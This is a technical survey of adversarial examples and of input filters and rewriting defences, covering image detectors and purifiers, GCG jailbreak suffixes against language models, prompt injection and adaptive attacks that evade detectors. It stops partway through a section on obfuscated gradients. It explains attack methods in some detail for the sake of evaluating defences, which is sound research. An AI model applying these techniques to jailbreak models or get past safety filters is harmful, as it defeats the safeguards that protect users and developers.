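# Input filters and paraphrasing defences against adversarial inputs, and why adaptive attackers break them

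## Adversarial inputs, the two kinds of input defence, and what an attacker may know

An adversarial input is an image, text or other data crafted to make a machine-learning model give an output its owner or user does not want. Research papers mostly call it an "adversarial example". The problem is older than today's AI systems. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) list attacks on spam filters from 2004. They report that two groups separately discovered in 2013 that a simple optimisation method produces adversarial inputs for neural networks.

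Some defenders respond by retraining the model on adversarial inputs. Others leave the model alone and put a component in front of it, which either blocks suspicious inputs or rewrites every input before the model receives it. Such a component takes little effort to add and works even when the defender cannot change the model. Whether it stops an attacker who knows about it depends on how attackers find adversarial inputs.

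### An altered photograph and an appended string

The best-known image example comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They added a faint pattern of noise to a photograph that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, had labelled "panda", and the label changed to "gibbon". The classifier's confidence was 57.7% in the correct label and 99.3% in the wrong one, according to the caption of a reprint in *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists. The noise changed each pixel value by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, so a person sees no difference.

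The noise was not random. Goodfellow and colleagues computed it as

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

where J measures how wrong a model with parameters θ is about an image x whose true label is y. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives, for every pixel, the direction of change that makes the error grow. The method then shifts all pixels by the same tiny amount ε, each in its harmful direction. Small shifts are enough because they add up. Take a unit that sums n inputs with weights of average size m: the attack changes its output by ε·m·n, which grows with the number of inputs, while no single input has moved by more than ε. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels itself out.

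For text, the standard example is the adversarial suffix. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) left such a request unchanged and appended a string of characters found by an optimisation program. The string usually reads as gibberish, but the model complied when it was added. The method elicited 99 of 100 harmful behaviours in a test set from Vicuna-7B, a small open model.

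The suffix is easy to see, but Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, point out that this matters little because no human checks what goes into a chatbot. An image attacker usually has to stay within a perturbation budget, the largest change the rules of the test allow, whereas a text attacker is in effect limited only by the maximum length of a prompt.

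### Where the defence sits

Write f for the model and x for the input. An input filter, or detector, is a component D that computes a score for x and blocks the input if the score reaches a threshold τ:

output = f(x) if D(x) < τ, otherwise a refusal

A rewriting defence is a function g that changes every input on its way in, so that the system as a whole computes

output = f(g(x))

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses this second notation for a large group of image defences. The preprocessor g might denoise the picture, and its designer wants it to leave a normal photograph nearly unchanged, so that g(x) ≈ x, while disrupting the adversarial pattern. Jain and colleagues applied both designs to text. Their filter blocks improbable strings. Their rewriter is a second language model that paraphrases the prompt, in the hope of preserving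 an ordinary instruction while breaking a finely tuned string of tokens.

A filter blocks some harmless prompts by mistake but leaves the rest unchanged, whereas a rewriter slightly alters every prompt and makes some answers worse. Jain and colleagues therefore suggest rewriting only the prompts that a filter has flagged, so that a false alarm leads to a slightly odd answer instead of a refusal.

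Neither defence removes the model's own mistakes. Against a filter, the attacker must find an input x′ where f(x′) is wrong and D(x′) stays under the threshold. Against a rewriter, the attacker must find an x′ where f(g(x′)) is wrong. The combination of f and g is just another function, which may have adversarial inputs of its own, and D is often a neural network with the same weakness as f. So the defence holds if such inputs do not exist or are too hard to find. These are very different guarantees, and the defender cannot tell from a failed attack alone which one they have.

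### How an attacker searches

Training a neural network means changing its parameters, with the data held fixed, to reduce a loss (a number measuring how wrong the output is). An attacker instead keeps the parameters fixed and changes the input by gradient descent. The attacker computes the gradient of a loss with respect to the input, takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this from the new point. The panda attack takes one such step, while Athalye and colleagues ran between 100 and 10,000.

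What should the loss be? Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, wrote the attacker's problem, up to a change of letters, as

minimise d(x, x + δ) + c · ℓ(x + δ), with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1

Here δ is the change to the image, d measures how large that change is, and ℓ is a misclassification loss, built so that it reaches zero exactly when the classifier outputs the class t that the attacker has chosen. The version they found most effective was

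ℓ(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , 0 )

where Z(x′)ᵢ is the raw score the network gives class i before it converts scores into probabilities. In words: by how much does the strongest rival class still beat the target? A plain requirement that the label be t would give the optimiser no slope to follow. This quantity does.

The constant c sets how much weight the search gives to reaching the wrong class relative to keeping the change small. If c is too small, the search stays close to the original picture and never reaches the wrong class, while too large a c makes it change the picture more than necessary. In Carlini and Wagner's runs on handwritten digits, the attack rarely succeeded for c below 0.1 and always succeeded for c above 1, but with more distortion. They therefore used a form of binary search to look for the smallest c that worked.

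The three common choices of d are L∞, the largest change to any one pixel value; L2, the ordinary Euclidean distance; and L0, the number of pixels that differ. Many tests reverse the problem by fixing a budget ε and finding the greatest loss the attacker can cause within it. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) acknowledge in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that such budgets match real threats poorly, since a real attacker need not keep a change small. They use them anyway on the grounds that a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

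An attacker can easily extend this objective to account for a known defence. If the defence is a filter, the attacker can add its score to the sum as another term. If it is a rewriter g, the attacker can replace ℓ(x + δ) with ℓ(g(x + δ)) and attack the whole pipeline at once, provided there is some way to get a useful gradient through g.

### Why text is harder to search than images

Gradient descent needs an input that can change by small amounts, but an image file stores pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255. These steps are so fine that Carlini and Wagner treated the values as continuous, solved the problem, and rounded at the end. Where rounding weakened an attack, they repaired it by adjusting one pixel value at a time, and this repair never failed.

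A language model takes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, with nothing halfway between one token and another. The model converts each token into a list of numbers, and an attacker can compute a gradient with respect to those numbers. But a step along that gradient nearly always lands on numbers that correspond to no token, and the nearest real token may have a quite different effect. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (*The Attacker Moves Second*, 2025) still judged gradient-based attacks on language models unreliable and recommended methods that work directly on the text.

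Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the algorithm of Zou and colleagues, uses the gradient only to shortlist replacement tokens. Its loss is the negative log probability that the model opens its reply by agreeing to the request, on the theory that a model that has begun to comply will continue. For every position in the suffix, the gradient gives a rough estimate of which replacement tokens would lower that loss. The algorithm draws a random batch of single-token swaps from these candidates, runs the model on each to get the true loss, keeps the best one, and repeats. An earlier method, AutoPrompt, fixed one position in advance at each step. Considering all positions instead made a surprisingly large difference, raising the success rate from 25% to 88% in a test of forcing the model to output an exact string. Summing the loss over many requests and several models yields one suffix that works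 widely. GCG takes far more computation than an attack on an image.

### Goals and access

A defence can only be judged against a threat model, which is a description of the attacker. Carlini and colleagues divide it into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Someone attacking an image classifier may want any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). Sometimes only one direction of error matters, as when an attacker wants malware to be classified as harmless.

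Adversarial inputs to language models are mainly jailbreaks or prompt injections. A jailbreak is a prompt a user writes to get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is a set of instructions that someone other than the user hides in data the model reads, such as a web page or an email. The user is often the victim. Vassilev and colleagues call this "indirect" prompt injection and also recognise a "direct" kind, in which the user overrides the application's instructions. Nasr and colleagues use the term only for attacks against the user, which is narrower and clearer. The distinction matters for input defences because a filter that screens only the user's message will miss instructions hidden in a web page.

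Knowledge comes in grades:

| Access | What the attacker has | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | The parameters of the model and of the defence | Computing gradients through the whole system |
| Grey-box | The kind of defence, but not all its parts (its parameters, say) | Gradients through the known parts, with a home-made substitute for the rest |
| Black-box, scores visible | Replies to queries, with probabilities | Measuring whether each small change helps |
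| Black-box, labels or text only | Replies to queries and nothing more | Trial and error on final answers |

The borders are not sharp. Athalye and colleagues let a white-box attacker know everything except the random numbers a defence draws when it runs. An attacker at the bottom of the table can also use a surrogate model, which the attacker controls and attacks in place of the hidden target, hoping that the result carries over. Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on small open models and then tried them on commercial systems of 2023. The suffixes had success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but only 2.1% on Claude.

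An attack can be static or adaptive whatever access the attacker has. A static attack, such as a published list of old jailbreak prompts, is prepared without regard to the defence under test. An adaptive attacker designs the attack against the finished defence, using whatever they know about it. Even someone with text-only access can adapt by noticing which phrasings a filter lets through and rewriting their prompts accordingly. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to 12 published language-model defences and got success rates above 90% against most of them, while most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

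### Why the strongest attacker sets the standard

Researchers normally assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. This assumption goes back to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a system should stay secure even when its design is public. A defence may still rely on a secret, as cryptography relies on keys, but Carlini and colleagues require that the defender can easily replace the secret if it leaks and that an attacker can't work it out by querying the system. Fresh randomness for each input meets both conditions, but a fixed random vector added to every output fails the second, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the actual one.

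*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) argues that white-box testing gives the most accurate measure of a defence because it permits the strongest attacks. Robustness to a white-box attacker also implies robustness to a black-box one, but not the reverse. However, the tester has to stay within the stated threat model. If a defence is claimed to be safe against L2 changes of up to 1.5, a larger change that defeats it may be worth knowing about but does not refute the claim.

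Jain and colleagues argue that white-box robustness is too high a bar for language models, because companies keep their parameters secret and anyone who had the parameters could simply retrain the model to stop refusing. They would instead test defences against a grey-box attacker with a limited computing budget. Nasr and colleagues assume the attacker has ample computing power, and do not count a defence as secure if a cluster of GPUs can beat it in a day. The retraining argument is a good one for jailbreaks but weaker for prompt injection, where the attacker wants to subvert somebody else's running system and gains nothing from a modified private copy. A grey-box result also holds only until the parameters become known or someone builds a good enough surrogate model.

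Ordinary testing cannot replace a search for the worst case. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, but an attacker does not sample at random and may find the fault directly. This creates the asymmetry that Athalye and colleagues describe, in which one working attack is enough to show that a defence can be bypassed, while the defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

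The same asymmetry affects how to read the usual measures. Attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. For classifiers, researchers often report robust accuracy, the share of inputs still classified correctly under attack. A filter also needs a false positive rate, the share of harmless inputs it blocks, because a filter could stop every attack by blocking everything. The first two measures depend on how many tries the attacker gets. If a filter stops 99% of attempts, and attempts succeed or fail independently, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

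## Detectors of adversarial images and the attack that fools classifier and detector together

A detector needs some property that separates adversarial images from ordinary ones. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) argued in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* that such a property must exist. If adversarial images followed the same distribution as the training data, the classifier would label them correctly. It mislabels them, so they must come from a different distribution, and a good statistical test with enough samples will find any difference between two distributions.

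Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) gave a geometric version of the same idea in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*. Natural images fill only a thin region, or manifold, within the space of all possible pixel combinations. A change that flips the classifier's label without altering what the picture shows should push the image off that manifold.

Neither argument rules out a successful adaptive attack. Grosse and colleagues' reasoning implies that the output of any one attack differs from the training data in some way, but the difference may change from one attack to the next, and a single image may not reveal it. An attacker who knows which property a detector measures can search for adversarial images that lack it.

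### What the detectors measure

The most direct approach is to train a second neural network to recognise adversarial images. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) trained a classifier, froze it, and made an adversarial copy of every training image. They then attached a small network to one of the classifier's inner layers and trained it to tell the originals from the copies. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, this detector was right more than 80% of the time against every attack that pushed the classifier's accuracy below 30%. Grosse and colleagues instead retrained the classifier with an extra class for adversarial images. Gong, Wang and Ku trained a separate network on the raw pixels.

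Hendrycks and Gimpel's *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (2016) used principal component analysis, which rewrites an image as a weighted sum of fixed patterns called principal components. The components are ordered by how much the training images vary along them, and the last ones account for almost no variation. Hendrycks and Gimpel divided each weight by its typical size and found that the weights on the last components varied far more in adversarial images than in clean ones. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, every image from a one-step attack lay more than 10 billion standard deviations from the clean average. Bhagoji and colleagues instead discarded the late components before classification, while Li and Li looked for anomalies in the principal components of the classifier's inner layers.

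Feinman and colleagues proposed two signals. The first is a density estimate. Let φ(x) be the activations of the classifier's last hidden layer, and let X_t be the training images of the class t that the classifier has assigned to x. Up to a constant factor, the density is

K(x) = average over s in X_t of exp( −‖φ(x) − φ(s)‖² / σ² )

where σ sets how quickly a training image's influence fades with distance. If x resembles many training images of its supposed class, K(x) is high. A low value suggests that the image does not belong there, and the detector flags it.

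The second signal is disagreement under dropout, a technique that switches off randomly chosen units of a network. The detector runs the classifier many times on one image with different units switched off, and computes

U(x) = average of ‖F_r(x)‖² − ‖average of F_r(x)‖²

where F_r(x) is the list of class probabilities from run r. If two runs both return (1, 0), U is 0. If one returns (1, 0) and the other (0, 1), the first term is 1, the second is 0.5, and U is 0.5. The hope is that a natural image keeps its label whichever units are missing, while an adversarial one depends on a particular configuration.

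Feinman and colleagues combined the two signals and reported an AUC of 92.6% on MNIST and 85.5% on CIFAR-10. (The AUC is the chance that a random adversarial image scores as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so guessing would give 50%.) But one of their attacks kept altering each image well after the label had flipped, and on CIFAR-10 only 4% of its images had higher uncertainty than the originals. Evidently an attack could make the classifier wrong without making it more uncertain. The density signal still caught most of these images, though nobody had yet tried to fool both signals deliberately.

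### Ten detectors and three attackers

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers, including all those above. The other two were a test by Grosse and colleagues that compares whole batches of images, and a method by Li and Li that blurs the image before classifying it. Carlini and Wagner used MNIST and CIFAR-10, on which their unprotected classifiers reached 99.4% and 91.5% accuracy.

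The detectors are tested against three attackers. The first mounts a static attack on the classifier, unaware that a detector exists. The second has white-box access to both the classifier and the detector. The third, a grey-box attacker, knows how the defender trained the detector but doesn't have its parameters or the exact training data, and attacks a surrogate trained on similar data.

All three used the L2 attack from Carlini and Wagner's 2016 paper, aimed at a chosen wrong class. They let the loss fall to −κ instead of stopping at zero, so the search continues until the target class's score exceeds the next highest by κ. A larger κ requires more distortion, but the resulting images fool other models more often.

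| Detector | Unaware attacker | White-box attacker (mean L2 distortion) |
|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues, extra class | Caught 98.5% on MNIST | Always succeeded; 2.05 → 2.26 |
| Gong and colleagues, separate network | Caught 98% on MNIST | Always succeeded; 2.05 → 2.31 |
| Metzen and colleagues, network on inner layers | Caught 81% on CIFAR-10, with 28% false positives | Evaded it; 0.169 → 0.227 |
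| Hendrycks and Gimpel, late components | Worked on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | Evaded it by leaving late components alone |
| Bhagoji and colleagues, early components only | No separate result | Easier to fool than an ordinary convolutional network |
| Li and Li, components of inner layers | First stage caught 62% on MNIST, with 37% false positives | Not needed |
| Grosse and colleagues, batch test | Missed batches of 100 on MNIST and 10,000 on CIFAR-10 | Not needed |
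| Feinman and colleagues, density | Worked on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | Evaded it on MNIST; 2.05 → 3.81 |
| Feinman and colleagues, dropout | Caught 75% on MNIST, 95% on CIFAR-10 | 98% success; 2.05 → 3.68 on MNIST |
| Li and Li, blurring | Undid 80% of attacks | No extra distortion |

Several detectors failed even against attacks that had not been adapted to them. Most of the original papers had used older, weaker attacks, and the detectors had learned patterns specific to those attacks. Metzen and colleagues' network caught 99% of simple attacks, but the best version Carlini and Wagner could train did much worse against their stronger attack. Grosse and colleagues had reported that their batch test needed only about 50 adversarial images, but against the stronger attack it detected nothing in the entire CIFAR-10 test set.

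The density detector failed on CIFAR-10 because it relies on adversarial images having a lower density than the original photographs, and in 80% of cases they had a higher one.

### Turning two networks into one

To fool a classifier and a separate detector at once, Carlini and Wagner combined the two networks into a single function that their existing attack could handle. Suppose the classifier has N classes with raw scores Z_F(x)₁ to Z_F(x)_N, and the detector has a score Z_D(x) that is positive when it flags the image. They defined

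G(x)ᵢ = Z_F(x)ᵢ for the N ordinary classes

G(x)_{N+1} = (Z_D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Z_F(x)ⱼ for one extra class, "adversarial"

Take an image whose top classifier score is 3. If Z_D is 0.5, the extra class gets 1.5 × 3 = 4.5, which beats 3, so G outputs "adversarial" and the system blocks the image. If Z_D is −0.5, the extra class gets 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, the ordinary class wins, and the image passes. (This works only while the top score is positive. Multiplying a negative score by 1.5 makes it smaller, so a flagged image would pass. An attacker can avoid the problem by adding a constant to all the classifier's scores, which changes neither their order nor the probabilities.)

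The attacker now runs the ordinary targeted attack on G. The loss is the gap between the target class's score and the highest score among the other classes, which now include "adversarial". In the example, if the target class is the one with a score of 3, the loss is 4.5 − 3 = 1.5 while the detector flags the image. It falls to zero once the score of the "adversarial" class drops to 3 or less, provided no other class scores above the target. Each step of gradient descent reduces the gap between the target and whichever other class currently scores highest.

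Carlini and Wagner multiply the scores instead of adding a penalty for detection. They chose this function, G, because it is mostly linear in the raw scores, which keeps the loss within a narrow range. If the loss varied over several orders of magnitude, no single value of the attack's weighting constant c would work.

The attack on G defeated the detectors built by Gong and colleagues and by Metzen and colleagues. Attacking the extra-class detector of Grosse and colleagues doesn't require G, because their retrained classifier already has the additional class and can be attacked directly. That detector caught 98.5% of attacks made without knowledge of it but none of those designed to evade it, and evading it took on average only 10% more distortion than fooling an unprotected network. For the detector network on inner layers, the increase was 34%, but the original distortion was so small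 that the images still looked identical to the originals.

Hiding the parameters did not help much either. Carlini and Wagner split the MNIST training set in half, trained one model with Grosse and colleagues' defence on each half, and used one as a surrogate for the other. The attack transferred 98% of the time both with and without the defence, with a mean distortion of 5.3 with it and 5.1 without it. Hiding the parameters roughly doubled the distortion the attacker needed, but it would have done so without any detector.

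Carlini and Wagner needed a different loss to defeat density estimation. They first ran their ordinary attack, then started a second search from the result, adding a penalty that fell to zero once the image's density exceeded that of half the training images. This worked on MNIST, though people could begin to notice the changes. The attacker needed only 100 random training images to estimate the density, and the attack worked equally well when the attacker had only 5% of the training set and the defender had used the other 95%.

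Metzen and colleagues had anticipated the combined attack and tested an attacker who follows a weighted mixture of the classifier's and detector's gradients. With a suitable weight, the attack cut the classifier's accuracy below 30% and the detector's to near chance. They then trained the detector against fresh attacks of this kind at every step, and its accuracy stayed above 70% for every weight they tried. Carlini and Wagner describe training their copy of the detector on a fixed set of adversarial images, so their result does not directly show that the hardened version fails. But 70% accuracy is low for a security filter when guessing gives 50%, and it was measured against a fairly weak attack.

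### The border pixels of handwritten digits

The detector fails despite the figure of 10 billion standard deviations, which Carlini and Wagner traced to the way MNIST was made. The digits are centred in a 28 × 28 frame, so the pixels around the edge are almost always exactly zero. Since these pixels hardly vary, principal component analysis puts them in the last components. The last 74 of the 784 components account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance in the training set.

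An attacker who does not know about the detector changes pixels across the whole image, including slightly at the border. The detector divides those border changes by their typical size in natural digits, which is almost zero, and gets a very large number. This difference between natural and adversarial digits is real, but it comes from the dataset. On CIFAR-10, where photographs fill the frame, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference for their attack. On MNIST, an attacker can leave the late components unchanged and search only among the early ones.

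Hendrycks and Gimpel had tried to evade their own detector by adding terms to the attack's loss that kept the variance of the late components within one standard deviation of the clean average. Their search found no adversarial digits, although such digits do exist, and it failed on 92% of the CIFAR-10 images they tried. They took this as a sign that evasion was difficult, but warned that later attacks might bypass the detector completely.

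Bhagoji and colleagues' defence tests the theory behind the detector. If adversarial inputs depended on late principal components, a classifier that ignored them should be much harder to fool. Carlini and Wagner trained 26 such classifiers. Fooling the best one, which kept 25 components, took nearly three times as much distortion as fooling the same network with all 784. But it was a simple fully connected network, and an ordinary undefended convolutional network was both more accurate and harder to fool. Discarding components before a convolutional network made no difference.

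### The dropout detector

Dropout was the hardest of the ten detectors to beat. Carlini and Wagner first attacked it with the same function G, replacing the detector's score with U(x) − τ, where τ is the threshold. The attack failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the images.

The attack failed because of its objective. U is computed from probabilities, which can change by orders of magnitude as the image changes, while the rest of G uses raw scores, which change much more evenly. No value of c suited both, and gradient descent got stuck. A researcher who stopped testing there could have reported that the defence survived a white-box attack.

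Their second attempt dropped U from the objective. They drew K random dropout patterns, fixed them to get K ordinary networks with scores Z₁ to Z_K, and minimised the sum of the usual losses:

ℓ′(x′) = ℓ_{Z₁}(x′) + … + ℓ_{Z_K}(x′)

If all K networks predict the target class, the network will probably predict it under a fresh random pattern too. The runs then agree, so U is small even though the attacker never optimised it. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

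Evading the dropout detector required more distortion. It rose from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST, close to what a person might notice, and about fivefold to 1.1 on CIFAR-10, where the changes remained invisible. Carlini and Wagner attributed this to the random dropout patterns, which put a white-box attacker in nearly the same position as one with a surrogate, because both have to fool a network they cannot see exactly. Consistent with this, the white-box images also fooled a separately trained model 90% of the time on MNIST, and 98% with slightly more distortion. They called dropout the only one of the ten defences that was "not completely broken", and considered randomisation the most promising direction for future work.

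### Attacks that waste less of the budget

Papers proposing later detectors often included an adaptive test, usually an attack that optimised the classifier's loss plus λ times the detector's score. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) explained in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* why this can make a weak detector look strong. The search may push the detector's score far below the threshold, which gains the attacker nothing, and use up the perturbation budget before the label changes, a problem they call perturbation waste. A better λ might prevent this, but the attacker does not know the right value in advance, and it may change during the search.

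Their first remedy is to work on one condition at a time. While the classifier's output is not yet the target class, the attack follows the classifier's gradient. Once it is, the attack follows the detector's. The two gradients often point in nearly opposite directions, however, so each step can undo the one before. Their second remedy removes the conflicting part. When working on the classifier's loss ℓ, the attack uses the direction

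∇ℓ − (∇ℓ · ∇D / ‖∇D‖²) ∇D

which is at right angles to the detector's gradient ∇D, so a small step barely changes the detector's score. When working on the detector, it swaps the roles.

Bryniarski and colleagues attacked four detectors that nobody had broken. They tried both remedies on three, and only the second on the fourth, which was slow to run. One of the four, the honeypot defence, trains the classifier so that attacks tend to find planted patterns, which the detector recognises. The original papers had reported attack success rates between 2% and 13%. The new attacks succeeded between 83% and 100% of the time with a budget of 0.01 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1 and thresholds set for 5% false positives. At the more usual budget of 8/255, they always succeeded. Attacks on the three CIFAR-10 detectors took a few minutes on one GPU.

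The right-angle version was not always better. Against a detector that reads the activations of dense layers, it reached 37% at the smaller budget, while the simple alternating version reached 83%. The result for the detector based on steganalysis (the search for hidden messages in images) comes from a version the team rebuilt, with a neural network in place of the original classifier and only the simpler of the two feature sets.

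Defenders have responded by training against the new attacks. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) extends Metzen and colleagues' hardening procedure to stronger attacks on both networks, including the right-angle attack. *USAD* (2026) still tests its statistical detector against an attack that maximises the classifier's loss minus the detection statistic, with no weight to balance the two terms. A good result on that test could mean that the detector is good or that the attack balanced the terms poorly.

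### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Most of these breaks came after publication, when another team had spent time designing an attack. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a way to judge claims about a detector before such an attack exists. Tramèr proved that a detector robust at distance ε can be turned into a classifier robust at distance ε/2. Before this result, the common assumption was that detecting an adversarial image is much easier than labelling it correctly.

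Count a system with a detector as robust on an image x if it labels x correctly and, for every altered image within ε of x, either rejects it or labels it correctly. Now build a classifier that never rejects anything. Given an image x̂, which an attacker may have moved by up to ε/2:

1. Run the original system. If it returns a label, output that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and output the label of that image.

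The search always finds an image, because the clean image x is within ε/2 of x̂ and the system accepts it. The search may find some other image x′ instead, but x′ is within ε/2 of x̂, and x̂ is within ε/2 of x, so x′ is within ε of x. The original system is robust within that distance and accepted x′, so it must have labelled x′ correctly. The new classifier therefore labels every x̂ within ε/2 of x correctly.

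Error-correcting codes work the same way, with valid messages corresponding to clean images. If a code can detect any pattern of up to k errors, its valid messages are far enough apart that the receiver can correct up to about k/2 errors by choosing the nearest valid message.

Step 2 requires searching every image in a ball around x̂, which is intractable when the detector is a neural network, so nobody can use this classifier in practice. It is still useful for checking whether a detector's claimed robustness is plausible. Tramèr took 14 published detectors and compared the accuracy claimed for each at ε with that of the best known classifier at ε/2. For 12 of them, the claim implied a classifier far better than any that existed. For example, one CIFAR-10 detector was reported to have 75% robust accuracy against L2 changes of 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45,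 where the best at the time reached 30%. The detectors' papers did not report any such breakthrough, and most of the detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks.

Another detector failed the check even though it had been tested against an adaptive attack. On CIFAR-10, at an L2 distance of 4, its ordinary error rate was 5%, and it missed at most 19% of attacks and wrongly rejected at most 20% of clean images. Even if none of these errors overlap, it would be right at least 56% of the time, while the best classifier at distance 2 was right 10% of the time. On MNIST, the same paper allowed changes of 8.9, more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. An attacker allowed changes that large can turn one digit into another, so the adaptive test was too weak.

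Tramèr doubts that even an impractically slow classifier could be that good, because the limit seems to be data rather than computation. Classifiers trained on adversarial images can already label every attacked CIFAR-10 *training* image correctly, but they fail on new ones. The construction needs no more training data than the detector did, and uses its extra computation only when it runs. This is a good reason to suspect the detectors' claims, but it doesn't prove that any given detector fails. Such a classifier might be possible, in which case the claims might be true.

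The reduction also works in reverse. A classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε by rejecting any image within ε/2 of one that the classifier labels differently. The detector also rejects some clean images, so its accuracy on clean images can fall to the classifier's accuracy under attack. Detection therefore allows about twice the perturbation budget. Results for certified defences, which have a mathematical proof of robustness, closely match this factor of two. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier Tramèr considered reached 39% robust accuracy at an L∞ budget of 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255.

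The same check applies to newer claims. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) reports that a detector raised one classifier's robust accuracy from 55.88% to 83.08% under the paper's own adaptive attack. By Tramèr's theorem, that result should be compared with the robust accuracy of the best classifiers at half the perturbation budget, which makes 83% less surprising. In the same experiments, the detector raised a much weaker classifier from 6.84% to 77.44%, which is a bolder claim and a better target for outside researchers to attack.

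*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) derives an exact detection test from a bound on how fast a network's output can change. But the test needs the clean original of the suspicious image, which a defender does not have, so the paper substitutes approximations.

An efficient version of the construction would make the theorem much stronger, but Tramèr thinks one is unlikely, at least by this method. The proof requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, so it does not cover adversarial patches (visible stickers that cover part of a scene) under their usual measure. The theorem also does not carry over directly to classifiers that screen prompts for language models, because a jailbreak need not be a small change to an existing prompt. Tramèr also leaves open whether randomness at test time, which made dropout the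 hardest detector to beat, can make a model more robust.

A defender may also benefit from seeing the test inputs before finalising the model, which is called transduction. In *Two Heads are Better than One*, Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) used Tramèr's technique to show that combining transduction with rejection can achieve robustness with significantly less training data. This requires the inputs to arrive in a batch, so it suits some uses better than others, and is a poor fit for a filter that must answer each request immediately.

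Tramèr's definition of robustness counts rejecting an altered image as a success, however slight the alteration. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, object that this rewards a system for rejecting images it could have labelled correctly. They penalise rejection more heavily when the change to the image is smaller, and train a classifier with a reject option under that penalty. On CIFAR-10, their classifier reduced the total loss under strong adaptive attacks by at least 7.3% compared with earlier methods.

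## Cleaning images before classification, from compression to diffusion models

Unlike a detector, a rewriting defence does not need to identify adversarial images. The approach sounds promising because compression, cropping and blurring could disrupt a perturbation tuned pixel by pixel, while a photograph of a dog still shows a dog after a good deal of such processing.

### What each defence does to the picture

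JPEG compression divides an image into small blocks and writes each block as a weighted sum of wave patterns. It then rounds the weights, most coarsely for the finest patterns. Bit-depth reduction rounds the pixel values themselves, say from 256 levels to 8. Either way, a small perturbation disappears unless it pushes some value across a rounding boundary.

Guo and colleagues tested both in 2018, along with cropping and rescaling, and proposed two stronger methods. One deletes random pixels and fills the gaps by total variance minimisation, which finds a smooth image that fits the remaining pixels. The other, image quilting, replaces small patches of the image with patches from clean images, joined along the least visible seams. The quilted image contains no pixels altered by the attacker, although the attacker still influences the choice of patches.

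The defence by Xie and colleagues rescales an image 299 pixels wide to a random width between 299 and 330, then places it at a random position on a blank square 331 pixels wide. That gives 12,528 combinations of size and position, and a perturbation tuned for one of them should be misaligned in the others.

PixelDefend and Defense-GAN are based on the idea that adversarial images lie off the manifold of natural images, and both try to move them back onto it using a generative model, which has learned to produce realistic images. PixelDefend's model assigns a probability to any image, and the defence searches within a small distance of the input for the most probable image it can find. Defense-GAN has a generator G that turns a list of numbers z into an image. The defence searches for the z whose image G(z) most resembles the input, then classifies G(z) instead of the input.

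Diffusion purification is the newest of these methods. A diffusion model makes images out of noise by removing the noise in many small steps. The purifier first adds noise to the input,

x_t = √α · x + √(1 − α) · ε

where ε is random Gaussian noise and α falls from 1 towards 0 as the amount of noise grows. It then runs the model's denoising steps to get back to a clean picture. The noise should drown the perturbation, and the denoiser has only ever learned to draw natural images. But noise also wipes out the content of the picture. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, varied the number of noising steps from 30 to 300. Accuracy on clean images fell throughout, while robust accuracy rose up to 200 steps and then fell as well.

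### Three ways to hide a gradient

An attacker who knows the preprocessor g can attack f(g(x)) as a single function. By the chain rule, the gradient they need is

∇ₓ ℓ(f(g(x))) = J_g(x)ᵀ · ∇ᵤ ℓ(f(u)), taken at u = g(x)

where J_g(x) is the matrix of derivatives of g, with one entry for the effect of each input pixel on each output pixel. If g is smooth, standard software computes all of this automatically and the defence often adds little. Many defences looked strong only because J_g was useless to the attacker. Athalye and colleagues named this condition "obfuscated gradients" and described three forms of it.

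*Shattered gradients* occur when a preprocessor has steps or jumps, which make its derivative zero, missing or wrong. Rounding, JPEG compression and quilting all cause them.

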